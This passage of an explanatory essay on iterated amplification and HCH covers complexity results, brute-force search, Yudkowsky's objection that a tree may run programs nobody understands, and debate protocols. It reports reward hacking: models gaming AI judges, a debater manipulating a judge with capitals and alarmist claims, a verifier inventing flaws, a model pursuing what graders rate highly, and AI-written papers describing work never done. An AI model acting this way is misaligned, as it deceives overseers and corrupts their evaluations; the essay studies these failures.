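The basic version of HCH is now called weak HCH. In weak HCH, a member asks a helper a question, receives a reply, and has no further contact with that helper. In strong HCH, a member can go back to the same helper, who remembers the earlier exchange. Messages can also contain pointers to other members. A member who knows that a helper understands one part of the problem can include a pointer to that helper in a question to someone else, who can then consult the helper directly.

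This seems to deal with lost discoveries quite well, because a member who suspects that something useful came up along the way can ask about it. Harth accepted this, but thought that strong HCH did little for his other problems. Each member still has a fixed time to ask questions and read replies, and a helper who remembers a skill may be no better at putting it into words.

Computer scientists can compare the two versions by asking which problems each could solve if its members followed the best possible instructions. In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), Evan Hubinger modelled a member as someone who can carry out any calculation whose length grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. He proved that weak HCH can solve every problem that a computer can solve with memory limited in the same way. A follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020), extends this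 to every problem in EXP, the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time. Strong HCH can solve any yes-or-no problem that a computer can settle at all.

The result for weak HCH uses a simple strategy. A member receives a program and a step number *i*, and has to report the machine's state at that step and the symbol it is reading. The member asks for the state and symbol at step *i* − 1, and for the symbols just to the left and right, then works out the answer from the program's rules. Similar questions cover the rest of the machine's tape, and the answer at step 0 is known. No member sees the whole tape, and a program that runs for 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps needs step numbers of only 302 digits. With pointers, members can pass along the tape itself and don't need to write down their position on it.

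These members never improve a method. They follow the same few rules for every program, yet a larger tree can run longer programs. A member who can handle numbers of 10,000 digits can take part in a calculation with 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps. So Harth's ceiling isn't mainly a limit on how much computation a tree can do.

But the proofs assume that somebody has already chosen the right program, and Harth's argument is about how a tree would find it. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who took part in the discussion of *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, also didn't expect real systems to work by simulating a Turing machine one step at a time. He pointed out that people have fixed resources, while the members in the proofs get more time for longer questions. He can solve small cases of a problem that is thought to be very hard in general, but he can't multiply a trillion numbers, which is an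 easy problem in the theory.

### Search by brute force

Shah also summarized Harth's sequence, agreeing with most of it but objecting to one restriction. Harth had ruled out brute force, in which a tree tries every possible way of dividing a problem, because no trainable system could imitate the result. He accepted that literal, unlimited HCH could use brute force.

Shah wasn't convinced that this exclusion was right. He wrote that amplification aims to approximate an enormous tree, perhaps one with about 2¹⁰⁰ (roughly 10³⁰) members. He saw no reason why a tree of that size, or even one with a billion members, should reason the way a person does, so comparing one of its members with a person who thinks for a hundred years could be misleading.

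Such a tree is more feasible than it sounds if distillation works. If every member consults two others, a tree with 99 levels below the top has 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 members. Start with a model that imitates one person working alone, and let each round of amplification and distillation add a level. If every round reproduced the larger tree perfectly, 99 rounds would be enough. Shah didn't expect perfect distillation, but guessed that its flaws might multiply the work by about a hundred. That would make about 9,900 rounds, which he still thought reasonable.

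Karatsuba's method gives some idea of what this much search could find. The useful hint, "multiply a+b by c+d", is 19 characters long. With an alphabet of 32 symbols, there are 32¹⁹ = 2⁹⁵ strings of that length. Members could build these strings by making one two-way choice at each level, so that after 95 levels every possible string has been written by some member. The remaining four levels give each string a team of 31 members to test it as a hint on some small multiplications. Almost all of the strings are gibberish, but one is Karatsuba's hint, and nobody needed any insight to write it down.

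Blind search gets around the alternating problem. In Harth's model, the value of the next answer depends on what the member already understands, because the member has to think of the question. In a blind search, a member who understands nothing can get an excellent question by luck, and the tree is large enough for somebody to be lucky. The search does need members who can recognize a good result, and a search this wide will also turn up strings that only look good to the judges. But where a mechanical test exists, as it does for proofs in a formal language, there seems to be no limit to what the search can find, because the tree can try every proof of a given length and then move on to longer ones.

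Every extra character makes the search 32 times as large, so a hint of 100 characters would need a tree with more than 10¹⁵⁰ members. Harth made a similar point about chess in a later comment, which appears in *All of Rafael Harth's Comments + Replies*. He said that people can make up for a lack of skill with brute force, but the amount they need grows exponentially. With perfect distillation, though, the same search would take only about 500 rounds, because each round doubles the size of the tree.

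That difference is also a reason to doubt that distillation could be nearly perfect. A tree of Shah's size could open a lock with a 29-digit code by having each member try a different code. If a wrong code gives no clue about the right one, a fast model has nothing to learn from this and would have to start again with every new lock. For such a search, Harth is right that training could not imitate the tree. Other searches have patterns that a model could use to reach the answer directly, and nobody knows in advance which hard problems have them.

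However, a tree can cross the universality threshold whether or not anyone can imitate it. Christiano put no limit on the number of members and allowed them to search by brute force. Harth asked a narrower question, about trees that training could plausibly approximate. A tree could therefore be universal in Christiano's sense and still be useless in the way Harth feared.

### Universality without better methods

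If Shah is right, a tree could be universal without ever improving its methods. Its members could keep adding characters and testing the results, treating the millionth problem just like the first. The search might well find Karatsuba's method, but the members would be no better at looking for the next one. Someone watching this tree for signs that it was learning to divide its work would see none, and might wrongly conclude that it was stuck.

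If Harth is right, the proposed sign can fail in the opposite way, because a tree can find better methods for some time and still have a ceiling. In his model, a method that doubled the gain from each answer would raise the ceiling from 304 to about 56,000. That would look like a breakthrough, but the tree would still stop there. Only methods that kept improving without limit, or notes that later members could always absorb in time, would remove the ceiling.

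Better methods matter most for trees with a limited number of consultations. A tree limited to 100,000 consultations can't try 10¹⁵⁰ strings, so it has to find a good hint another way. So Stuhlmüller's claim that a very capable tree must reason about how to divide its work is much more plausible for systems people could build than for HCH, which can be as large as it needs to be.

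## The case that success would mean running a program nobody in the tree understands

Harth doubted that a tree could find good enough sub-questions for very hard problems, but Yudkowsky's objection applies even if it can. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, he asked how members who live for one day could arrive at ideas that none of them has time to learn. The only way he could see was for them to carry out the steps of an AI program without understanding it. The tree might then be very capable, but its members' good intentions would have no effect on what it did.

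### Hessian-free optimization in one-day lives

Yudkowsky imagined a clever member who knows only arithmetic in the morning, can understand algebra by the evening, and is then gone. He asked how a system of such members could invent Hessian-free optimization. This method trains neural networks using the curvature of the error (how fast its slope changes) without writing out the Hessian, the full table of second derivatives. For a network with a million adjustable numbers, that table would have 10¹² entries.

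He chose Hessian-free optimization as the example, though he knew people had stopped using it, because it has no simple metaphor. Acceleration gives people a feel for second derivatives, but he knew of nothing similar that would explain this method well enough for someone to build with it. Even if a good metaphor exists, he thought a person without calculus would be very unlikely to invent it.

At least one part of the method is easier than this suggests. To find out how the slope changes in some direction, you can measure it, take a small step that way and measure it again. If the network has only two adjustable numbers, the slope is a pair of numbers, say (5, 7) at the start and (5.8, 8.1) after a step of 0.1. Subtracting and dividing by 0.1 gives (8, 11), which is all the information the method needs about curvature in that direction. Someone who had learned algebra that day could probably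 follow this.

But a member could also do the subtraction without any explanation. They would receive two lists of numbers, return a third, and have no idea whether the network would sort photographs or design weapons. Yudkowsky compared members in this position to an immortal dog trained to operate a Turing machine.

This argument depends heavily on how short the members' lives are. Yudkowsky thought a civilization of long-lived copies of Christiano could do good things. But as he understood the plan, members had to stop after a day because nobody could collect enough training examples if each took a month. A million examples would take about 2,700 years of human work at a day each, and about 83,000 years at a month each.

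### Good members and a bad tree

The philosopher John Searle imagined a person in a room who speaks only English and answers Chinese messages by following rules for handling the symbols. Searle argued that nothing in the room understands Chinese. Yudkowsky thinks the room as a whole could understand it even though the person doesn't. He argues that if the room orders a meal in Chinese, the person inside has no say in what it orders. In the same way, a tree could fail to be kind or honest even if all its members are.

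Christiano once described to Yudkowsky a system of people who live for a day and pass around each other's phone numbers, with nobody knowing the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". He didn't think letting members break the rules when something seemed wrong would help, because members who don't understand Hessian-free optimization or the plans that use it can't tell whether the system is using it for good or evil.

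This shows that good members don't guarantee a good tree, but not that the tree will be bad. Christiano replied that he had never relied on such a guarantee. In his view, systems go against their users' wishes because of specific optimization pressures, which select for something the users don't want. He hoped to start with weak systems free of harmful optimization, combine them without introducing any, and repeat. He agreed that well-meaning members could still carry out harmful optimization, and that amplification would then have solved nothing.

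One commenter accused Christiano of wilful blindness, arguing that even ordinary people who work for others pursue their own ends. Christiano answered that removing the pressure was his goal and he didn't claim to have done it. He worried that some messages might spread through the tree just because they were good at spreading, and that members might sometimes form harmful plans of their own. He also expected members to search deliberately for powerful solutions to keep up with competitors, perhaps without being able to control what they found. Looking for better ways of dividing work is a search of this kind, so the activity that would produce the proposed sign is also one of the risks.

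A reader named Eli compared the tree with companies, which do things that no employee could do alone. He thought companies usually go only moderately wrong because their executives have a good idea of the whole plan. He concluded that a group could run a dangerous program that nobody in it understood, but that a hierarchy need not do so if the people at the top have an overview.

A consultation tree can work like such a company. In Christiano's example about salt and sugar, the person who asks how much sugar dissolves in a litre of water knows why they want the number and would notice if the reply were about something else. When a tree simulates a Turing machine, however, a member asked about step *i* − 1 knows only that somebody is working on step *i*. Yudkowsky's objection is much stronger against this second kind of tree.

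### Human transistors

Alex Zhu, the sceptic whom Christiano asked about 100,000 scientists working for a week each, used his own example of copying a human mind into a computer and running it 10,000 times as fast. He thought that however a tree divided this problem, solving it would take at least as much general reasoning as a competent scientist does in a year. Somebody or something would have to build up new knowledge and draw conclusions from it. If no member lives long enough to do this, the reasoning has to happen in a kind of virtual machine, with the members as its "human transistors". Zhu compared the members to ants and the machine to the colony.

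More members don't necessarily help. In the table, the total time assumes that the scientists work around the clock.

| Group | Total time | Zhu's view |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 scientists with a week each | 1,900 years | Could probably match one scientist's year |
| 10 million scientists with ten minutes each | 190 years | Could not match one scientist's week without becoming transistors |
| A trillion scientists with ten minutes each | 19 million years | More doubtful than the scientists with a week each |

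Together, the trillion scientists have about 10,000 times as much time as the first group, yet Zhu trusted them less. He thought of alchemists, who could learn only so much in one lifetime and partly made up for it by passing condensed insights to the next generation. Scientists with a week might spend a day or two absorbing what earlier scientists had found and use the rest to add something. At 250 words a minute, a person can read 240,000 words in two eight-hour days, about the length of a large textbook. A scientist with ten minutes can read 2,500 words, and then has no time left to add anything.

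Zhu had not thought carefully about the ten-minute figure and said he might change his mind about it. He was more confident that members with two minutes could not work together safely. The problem is a matter of degree, since the less of the existing knowledge a member can take in, the more of the real thinking happens where no member can see it.

If the members realize that they don't know how to make the virtual machine safe, they can refuse to run it, which leaves the problem unsolved, or run it anyway and risk a catastrophe. Zhu expected well-meaning members to refuse. Careful members could therefore get stuck at a level that equally able but reckless members would pass.

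### A theory that nobody knows as a whole

Christiano's own puzzle about the relativity textbook raises a similar difficulty. He later answered that different members can be responsible for different parts of a theory, which is easier to judge with an example. One part of general relativity is that freely falling objects follow the straightest possible paths through space and time, and another is that matter and energy determine how space and time curve. Suppose a member has to write a sentence about starlight that passes close to the Sun. They ask one group how the Sun curves the space and time around it, and get back a pointer to a long calculation. They pass this pointer to a second group and ask how far the light turns. The second group replies with 1.75 arcseconds, a tiny angle, and the member can write the sentence without knowing any calculus. Someone else can check the figure against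 the chapter on Newton's theory, which predicts half as much.

Each member in this example works on a question with a meaning and can ask why they need the answer, so the members are not transistors in Zhu's sense. Deciding which facts a reader needs, and in what order, is harder because it seems to require some view of the whole theory.

Christiano asked Zhu what people can do with knowledge in their heads that a group could not do with the same knowledge spread among its members. Another participant suggested work in which many lines of thought inform each other. A chess player who discovers something in one line of play uses it in all the others, but in a tree the members who study different lines never meet. Christiano replied that a member can get the same benefit by asking the tree to work through the other line from the beginning. This is very wasteful, but HCH has no limit on its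 size.

The same participant thought this made the members' good intentions irrelevant. If the tree is only a large calculation, its members just have to do their jobs faithfully, and the result depends on whether somebody chose a good calculation. He thought choosing one was as hard as the original problem of building an AI system that does what people want.

Christiano recognized that even if members can divide up anything they can formalize, they may not be able to tell whether a theory they manipulate formally only makes predictions or also pursues a goal.

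### Checking what the tree runs

A tree might search through many programs and find one that predicts experiments extremely well, even though no member can explain how it works. The program might be harmless, or it might be an "optimization daemon", Christiano's term for a program that pursues its own aims and might predict well only until it had a chance to do something else.

Christiano pointed out that such a program has to think to cause harm, including about how to subvert the tree. If members can divide up the work of understanding those thoughts, they can catch the program without any of them understanding all of it. He also argued that understanding the program's thoughts is easier than the search that found the program, because the members need only do searches like the ones the program does internally. If one of those searches finds another program that nobody understands, they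 inspect that too, and each inspection is easier than the last.

There is good reason to expect the searches to get smaller. Suppose the tree tests a million programs for a thousand steps each. The whole search takes a billion steps, but each program has at most a thousand for planning. However, the tree will probably run the winning program for much longer than the test. A program that gets a million steps can make plans it had no time to make in the test, and the members need to foresee those too.

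A small search can also be hard to understand. Christiano's argument works only if members can divide the job of understanding a program, and the dispute is about whether they can divide hard intellectual work. Harth's doubts apply here too, because an inspector has to know what to ask. It may still be easier to find out whether a program is secretly working against its users than to invent the program, but the argument assumes this without proving it.

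### Longer lives and tight bottlenecks

If short lives are the problem, a system could lengthen its members' lives in stages. Josh Clymer proposed this for AI workers in *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* (2025), using Yudkowsky as his example. An AI that faithfully simulates three months of Yudkowsky's work builds one that simulates six months, which builds one that simulates a year, and so on. Seven doublings turn three months into 32 years. At each stage, many copies of the current worker together produce what the next worker would produce. Clymer was willing to bet that ten copies with three months each could verify that a six-month worker was as competent as it should be.

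Yudkowsky didn't think anyone could train an AI to simulate him successfully without it becoming dangerous. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected to the doubling in a comment. In many calculations, each step needs the result of the one before, so extra workers can't save much time unless there are exponentially many. With that many, any circuit of logic gates can be rewritten with just two layers. Each gate in the first layer detects one input for which the answer is yes, and the gate in the second checks whether any of them is on. For an input of 100 bits, this could take around 10³⁰ gates.

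The workers could also take turns, but then each could pass only a limited amount of information to the next. Wentworth argued that there must be many calculations that can't pass through such a bottleneck every few steps. Giving each worker a trivial job, such as acting as a single logic gate, avoids this problem and lets the group compute anything. But a circuit made of safe gates is not necessarily safe, which brought Wentworth to Yudkowsky's objection.

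His point about extra workers is a serious problem for Clymer's plan but a much smaller one for HCH, which has exponentially many members. The bottleneck also limits what one member can read more than what the tree can store. Hubinger's proofs show that even weak HCH can run an exponentially long program without any member seeing the whole tape, though this is the option in which members act as logic gates.

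Wentworth's argument therefore suggests that a tree may have to run a program its members don't understand to get past the bottleneck. It doesn't limit what HCH can compute. Christiano proposed a divided theory to avoid this choice, in which each member understands a part and can look up the rest. Wentworth claimed that such approaches fail in general, which leaves open whether they fail for the problems people most want to solve. Clymer agreed that his own scheme was far from the best possible, and didn't expect safety to scale efficiently that way.

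### Better methods that no member can follow

Yudkowsky had a separate doubt about capability. He wasn't sure that people with an IQ of 90 who lived for one day would ever invent fire or the wheel, no matter how many there were. Christiano accepted that amplification can't do better than a person who thinks for an arbitrarily long time, but he expected even people with little time to reach good enough answers eventually.

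The objection about understanding is separate from that doubt, and it applies even if a tree can improve its methods. Karatsuba's method doesn't raise this problem, because any member who knows algebra can see why it works. But a tree might search through ways of organizing its own members and find one that solves far more problems, for reasons that none of them can explain. The tree would then show the proposed sign, and it may have crossed the universality threshold if the threshold is only about capability, but its members' good intentions would no longer be a reason to trust it.

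Christiano's definition of reachability is stricter than this, because it depends on how happy people would be with a policy. A tree that became brilliant by running a hostile program would not have reached a better policy by this definition, as long as people could foresee the situations in which the program would act against them. So better methods could show that a tree is becoming more capable without showing that it is reaching policies people would want.

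Christiano made a similar distinction when he predicted that people could learn to break the design of Hessian-free optimization into tiny pieces. He said they would do it in a way that looked "fair", meaning they would not be acting as human transistors. A tree that designed the method by simulating an AI one logic gate at a time would solve Yudkowsky's problem but would not meet that standard.

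## Whether the system can tell that a new method is better

A tree that produces a new way of splitting a task still has to decide whether to use it. A tree of unlimited size can produce good methods by brute force, since it will eventually write down every possible method. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about whether the tree could tell which ones are good.

### AlphaGo and a network that never learns who won

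Christiano had offered AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, as a model of amplification, and Yudkowsky discussed the example in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*. AlphaGo searches through many possible continuations before each move. A neural network learns to predict which moves this search will favour, and the next search uses the improved network, so it finds better moves with the same amount of computation. Yudkowsky agreed that this works. He said it does because every game ends with a result determined by the rules of Go.

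He then imagined a Go network that has no access to results. It refines an internal state step by step, and its moves get somewhat better the longer it runs. An engineer trains a second network to jump straight to the state that the original reaches after 100 steps, lets it continue from there for 200 more, and trains again. This resembles amplification followed by distillation, but it only brings the network sooner to the moves it would have settled on by running forever, and Yudkowsky assumed that those moves aren't especially good.

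Amplification can work only if whatever it starts from would become very smart with unlimited time. Christiano relies here on his expectation that people eventually converge on good enough answers.

The engineer never shows the network the results of Go games, but members of a tree of people who know the rules could play a thousand games with each of two methods and count the wins. Yudkowsky's contrast therefore matters most for questions where nobody can check which method did better.

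### Proofs, scores and opinions

In mathematics, a tree can use a proof checker, a program such as Lean that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or whether any member understands it. If one method proves 40 theorems from a list of 100 and another proves 60, the results show that the second did better on that list. Somebody still has to read the formal statements to see whether they express what people wanted to know, because the checker can't do that.

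Many other tasks have a score, such as how long a program takes to run or whether a forecast comes true. The tree can try two methods on the same kind of task and compare their scores, although small improvements take many more attempts to detect. If the old method succeeds half the time, it takes about 200 attempts with each method to distinguish a rise to 60% from chance, and about 5,000 to distinguish a rise to 52%.

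Scores can also mislead when the test tasks are easier than the real ones. Toom and Cook's methods for multiplying numbers by splitting them into many parts save work only when the numbers are long. A tree that compared methods on short numbers, where it could run thousands of trials, would reject the methods best for long ones.

For a research plan or a piece of advice, there may be no proof and no score that arrives in time. The members then have to rely on their own judgement, as the Go network does.

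### Why checking helps, and how much of it a long task needs

Even without an outside score, checking an answer can be far easier than producing it. Nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to find the two prime factors of a well-chosen 617-digit number, but anyone with a computer can multiply two proposed factors and check the result. If better methods are also easier to check than to find, members who would never think of one could still recognize it.

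A large tree needs such a gap between producing and verifying because errors build up. Suppose an answer depends on 1,000 steps, each with an independent 99.9% chance of being right. The chance that all of them are right is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Now suppose members check every step and correct every error they catch.

| Steps | No checking | Checks catch 90% of errors | Checks catch 99% of errors |
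|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 37% | 90% |

For a task ten times as long, the checks have to let through a tenth as many errors per step to give the same result. Checks on real tasks can be less strict, since many errors don't affect the final answer.

An error about methods can do more damage than an error in one answer. If a tree adopts a worse way of checking, it will judge the next proposal that way and may accept another bad one. Keeping the old methods and repeating old comparisons gives some protection if at least one check doesn't depend on the new method.

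### Searching until something fools the judge

Yudkowsky also warned that the members of a large tree, working together, might amount to a clever search for whatever gets their approval. If the members are people of modest ability who live for a day, he expected the search to find ways to manipulate them. Christiano accepted the danger and hoped to settle their disagreement by testing simple tasks on which their intuitions differed.

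When better methods are rare, a wide search can produce more false approvals than real improvements. Suppose that one proposed method in a million is better, and that the members always recognize it but also wrongly approve one in every 10,000 of the others. A search through a million proposals then gives them about 101 approved methods, of which 100 are no better. For most approved methods to be better, the members would have to wrongly approve fewer than one in a million of the others. If better methods become rarer as the tree improves, the members' judgement has to keep getting more accurate.

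Brown-Cohen and Kenton found this kind of failure in an experiment at Google DeepMind, described in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained language models on competition mathematics, using another model's verdict on each solution as the reward. They used the true answers only to measure accuracy. The judge's approval rose throughout training, while accuracy rose and then fell. This happened in every set-up they tried where a single model trained against the judge.

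Adding an opponent made accuracy rise to a higher peak and stay there. One model, Alice, wrote a solution, another, Bob, attacked it, and the judge read both before deciding. This closed about 45% of the gap between the best accuracy with the judge alone and the best accuracy with the true answers as the reward. If those two figures had been 60% and 80%, for example, the best accuracy with debate would have been 69%.

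But Bob also learned to manipulate the judge. His criticisms pointed out specific mistakes, but in bold type and capital letters, and they insisted that Alice's solution contained a catastrophic flaw. Accuracy collapsed in early experiments, so the researchers had to limit how much of his text the judge could see. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong enough training will find the weaknesses of any fixed judge, however intelligent, unless something in the training prevents it.

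This is worrying for the proposed sign, because a tree that tracked only its own verdicts would have recorded steady improvement long after its methods had started to get worse. Its records would look just like those of a tree that had crossed the universality threshold.

An opponent also can't make up for a judge who is too weak to follow the argument. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for an answer. Debate did better only when the judge was above a certain level of ability.

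### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Members who can't judge a proposal as a whole can ask for the argument behind it and check that piece by piece. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), described a serious difficulty with this, called the obfuscated arguments problem. They had people debate physics questions in front of judges who knew less physics. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that an honest opponent couldn't find, even when the opponent knew that the conclusion was false.

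One illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. The honest debater shows that it has prime factors by running a test that detects such numbers without factoring them, and proves that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater says that the number has no prime factor below some value X and none above X, so it has none. The honest debater knows that one of these two claims is false but can't say which without beginning to factor the number. The dishonest debater can likewise say that some step in the honest proof must be wrong but that it is hard to say which.

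A judge might see through this case, because it is clearly easier to find a mistake in the proof than to factor the number. Barnes and Christiano also gave a general recipe. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks some statement A that seems about 50% likely to be true, and makes two claims:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these claims is false. If A is false, it is the first. If A is true, it is the second, because F is false. The debater can defend each claim in the same way with a new statement, and exactly one of the resulting four claims will be false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, only one of which is false, and even the person who built the argument may not know which. A judge who checks 100 claims at random has about a 10% chance of finding it.

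An honest argument can look just like this, since it may also be long and fail if any step is wrong. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough for them to find a single flaw, or robust enough to still hold if it has several.

They thought amplification might have the same limit, because a tree can split a question into parts, some of which its members can't answer. Suppose a new method splits each problem into 1,000 sub-questions that all look reasonable, and members reliably get one of them wrong. Someone who checks 20 at random will miss the bad one 98% of the time. HCH could check all 1,000, so this example doesn't show that an unlimited tree must get stuck. But it is harder to train a model on the tree's answers, because the trainers can do only a small part of the checking.

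People also know things that they can't support with an argument of this kind. Barnes and Christiano thought that experts are entitled to 90% confidence in many more answers than they could justify to a layperson step by step. An experienced researcher's feeling that one approach is more promising than another seems to be knowledge of this sort, and a tree would need it to compare two untested methods.

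### Estimating where the flaw might be

Prover-estimator debate, proposed in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), removes the need to locate the flaw. The prover, Alice, divides a claim into smaller ones. The estimator, Bob, only has to say how likely each is to be true. Alice then chooses one where she thinks Bob's probability is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. She divides that claim in turn, and they continue until they reach a claim that a person can judge directly. At each stage, Alice gains if she was right about the direction of Bob's error, and gains more if the error was larger.

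Suppose Alice divides a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each part a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably choose a true part, so Bob is off by only ten percentage points. If she hides the flaw in the same way again, he is off by about one point at the next level. She earns almost nothing, because she can't find the flaw either.

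Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can do this well with a modest multiple of Alice's computing power if each claim has only a few parts. The computing power he needs includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of parts, which is 512 for three parts and about a billion for ten.

The protocol must also let an honest Alice win, which requires her argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if changing each part's answer with a probability of at most ε changes the conclusion with a probability of at most ρ·ε. The smaller ρ is, the less the conclusion depends on any one part. Suppose somebody claims that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove that majority, so ρ is 4. For an argument that needs all of its 1,000 steps to be right, ρ is 1,000. If each step has a 0.1% chance of being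 wrong and no two errors ever occur together, one of the steps is certain to be wrong.

Stability also determines how many debates the training requires, which is roughly ρ raised to the number of levels. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that is about 1,000 debates, far fewer than the 100,000 parts at the bottom of the full argument when every claim has ten parts. If every part of a proof matters, ρ is 10 at each level, and the training requires roughly 100,000 debates.

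The protocol therefore only partly solves the problem of obfuscated arguments. Bob can defend against a dishonest Alice even when her argument is unstable, but the protocol will reject some true conclusions because nobody can find a stable argument for them. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, and an honest Alice must know the answers to the parts of her argument. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, three of the paper's six authors, found an error in the original main theorem and corrected it by changing the definition of stability.

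In practice the incentives may not work as the theory predicts. In *When Debate Fails* (2026), Guan and Hou built a version of the game with language models on long reasoning tasks. They reported misaligned incentives even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

A tree that is comparing methods can use stability to decide what kind of argument to ask for. An argument that one method did better on most of 300 varied problems is stable, because a few bad results won't overturn it. An argument that the method must work for 300 reasons, all of them essential, is unstable because it fails if any one of them is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggested that future protocols might require machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and use debate for less exact ones.

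### A prover and a verifier that improve together

Most proofs that people write are not in a form that Lean can check. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, tried to train a model to judge such proofs. They had noticed that models trained only to get the right final answers often accepted proofs with obvious gaps. These models were little better at checking proofs than at writing them, so their checking could do little to improve their writing.

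The researchers began with 17,503 competition problems. A model wrote proofs, and mathematicians scored a sample of them 1 if complete, 0.5 if sound with minor errors and 0 if fatally flawed. A verifier learned to list each proof's flaws and predict the score. But it could earn the full reward by giving a bad proof a low score and inventing the reasons for it, so the researchers trained a meta-verifier to check whether the listed flaws existed and justified the score. With its help, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, as judged by the meta-verifier, and the scores stayed as accurate as before.

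At first, the model that wrote the proofs tended to call them correct even when the verifier could easily find the flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore had it assess each proof it wrote, with 76% of the reward for the proof and 24% for an accurate assessment. A worthless proof could still earn 0.24 if the model rated it worthless, but earned nothing if the model rated it perfect. The model's best strategy was to find and fix as many problems as possible before finishing.

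As the proofs improved, the verifier had to improve too. For each new proof, the system produced many separate analyses and used meta-verification to check any problems they reported. It gave the proof the lowest score that enough confirmed analyses supported, or full marks if no analysis found a real problem. Unclear cases were sent to human experts or discarded. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels completely replaced human ones, and spot checks found that they agreed well with the experts' judgments.

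At its highest setting, the finished model kept 64 candidate proofs for each problem, analysed each one 64 times and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians gave it full marks on five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90.

This is good evidence against a simple reading of Yudkowsky's contrast. The system's judgement started from human scores, but it kept improving after people stopped supplying them, and outside experts confirmed the results. Checking a reported problem is easier than finding one, so the system could use its ability to check problems to train its ability to find them.

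Repeating the analysis corrects for careless mistakes but can reinforce a blind spot. If one analysis has a 10% chance of detecting a flaw, at least one of 64 independent analyses will detect it 99.9% of the time. But if the model can't detect that kind of flaw at all, all 64 will miss it, the system will give the proof full marks, and the next verifier will learn from that label. Researchers designed this procedure, so the system was applying a good method of checking rather than discovering one.

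### Models as judges of open-ended work

Proofs are unusual because experts mostly agree on what counts as a flaw. AI judges have done worse with less exact work. According to Inc. Russia, a business news outlet, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine AI systems 15 open problems in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. An AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, found that 114 of the 135 resulting papers failed a check of scientific honesty, in most cases because they described work that the system hadn't done. Weak self-checking was one of the most common faults. Scientists always agreed with the judge about the direction of the research, but they agreed about quality only about two thirds of the time.

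The judge, GPT-6 Astra, was also one of the nine competitors, and it came first, with 11 papers free of violations against six for the runner-up. It may have been the best, but we can't rule out favouritism.

Language models that act as judges tend to favour their own output, and Shao and colleagues similarly found that their model overrated its own proofs. A tree made of such models would tend to underrate a better method from outside when comparing it with its own. When both methods come from the tree, it is less clear which way the bias would go. It might favour the method that produces work more like what the members already write, which would usually be the old one.

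Models that do well on benchmarks won't necessarily be good judges of open-ended work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that staff at Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The test held models to the same standards as people, and the two leaders, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard for an employee. These tests measured the models' work and not their judgement, but a model that could reliably see what was wrong with its work would have had a good chance to improve it before handing it in.

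In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought that GPT-6.2 Astra solved extremely hard problems but often misjudged what the user wanted. He also found it very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader would rate highly. If members like this proposed methods to each other, they would be capable of the wide search that Yudkowsky feared but poor at judging the methods it turned up.

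### Where a tree could certify its own methods

A tree is most likely to recognize a better method in formal mathematics and in programming tasks with an exact specification. It can try a new method on thousands of problems, use a checker to identify the correct solutions, and adopt the method if it solves more of them than the old one. This has no obvious limit, because harder theorems provide harder tests. The members don't need to understand why the method works, so a tree could certify the kind of methods Yudkowsky considered dangerous.

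Games, engineering and short-term forecasting come next. The tree can certify a method there as long as the score measures what people care about and new results keep arriving. Time can be the main limit. To find out whether a method improves ten-year forecasts, the tree must either wait ten years or test the method on past events, which is a fair test only if its members don't already know what happened.

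Checking proofs written in ordinary language also seems feasible, after some human help at the start. For research plans, ethical questions and political advice, there is no equivalent of a proof checker so far. The case for a tree in these areas depends on Christiano's expectation that people would converge on good answers if they thought for long enough.

A tree could also apply a general method from one domain to another. Over thousands of theorems, it might find that it does better when it starts with a simple special case. It could then do the same when someone asks for advice about a constitution. There, a simple special case might leave out everything that matters, and no score would show that the method had stopped helping.

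## What trials with people have shown

Yudkowsky doubted that members who live for one day could invent Hessian-free optimization. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Christiano replied that the one obvious way he saw to convince Yudkowsky was to run the experiment. Ought, which had Christiano on its board, tried to run it with people and much easier problems.

The fifteen minutes per member in Stuhlmüller's talk come from a thought experiment, and participants in the real trials usually had less time. By July 2018, Ought (2018) had run only informal trials in which one person did all the splitting and answering. That person knew the whole problem, so these trials couldn't show what happens when each member sees only a piece of it.

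### Reading comprehension in 90 seconds

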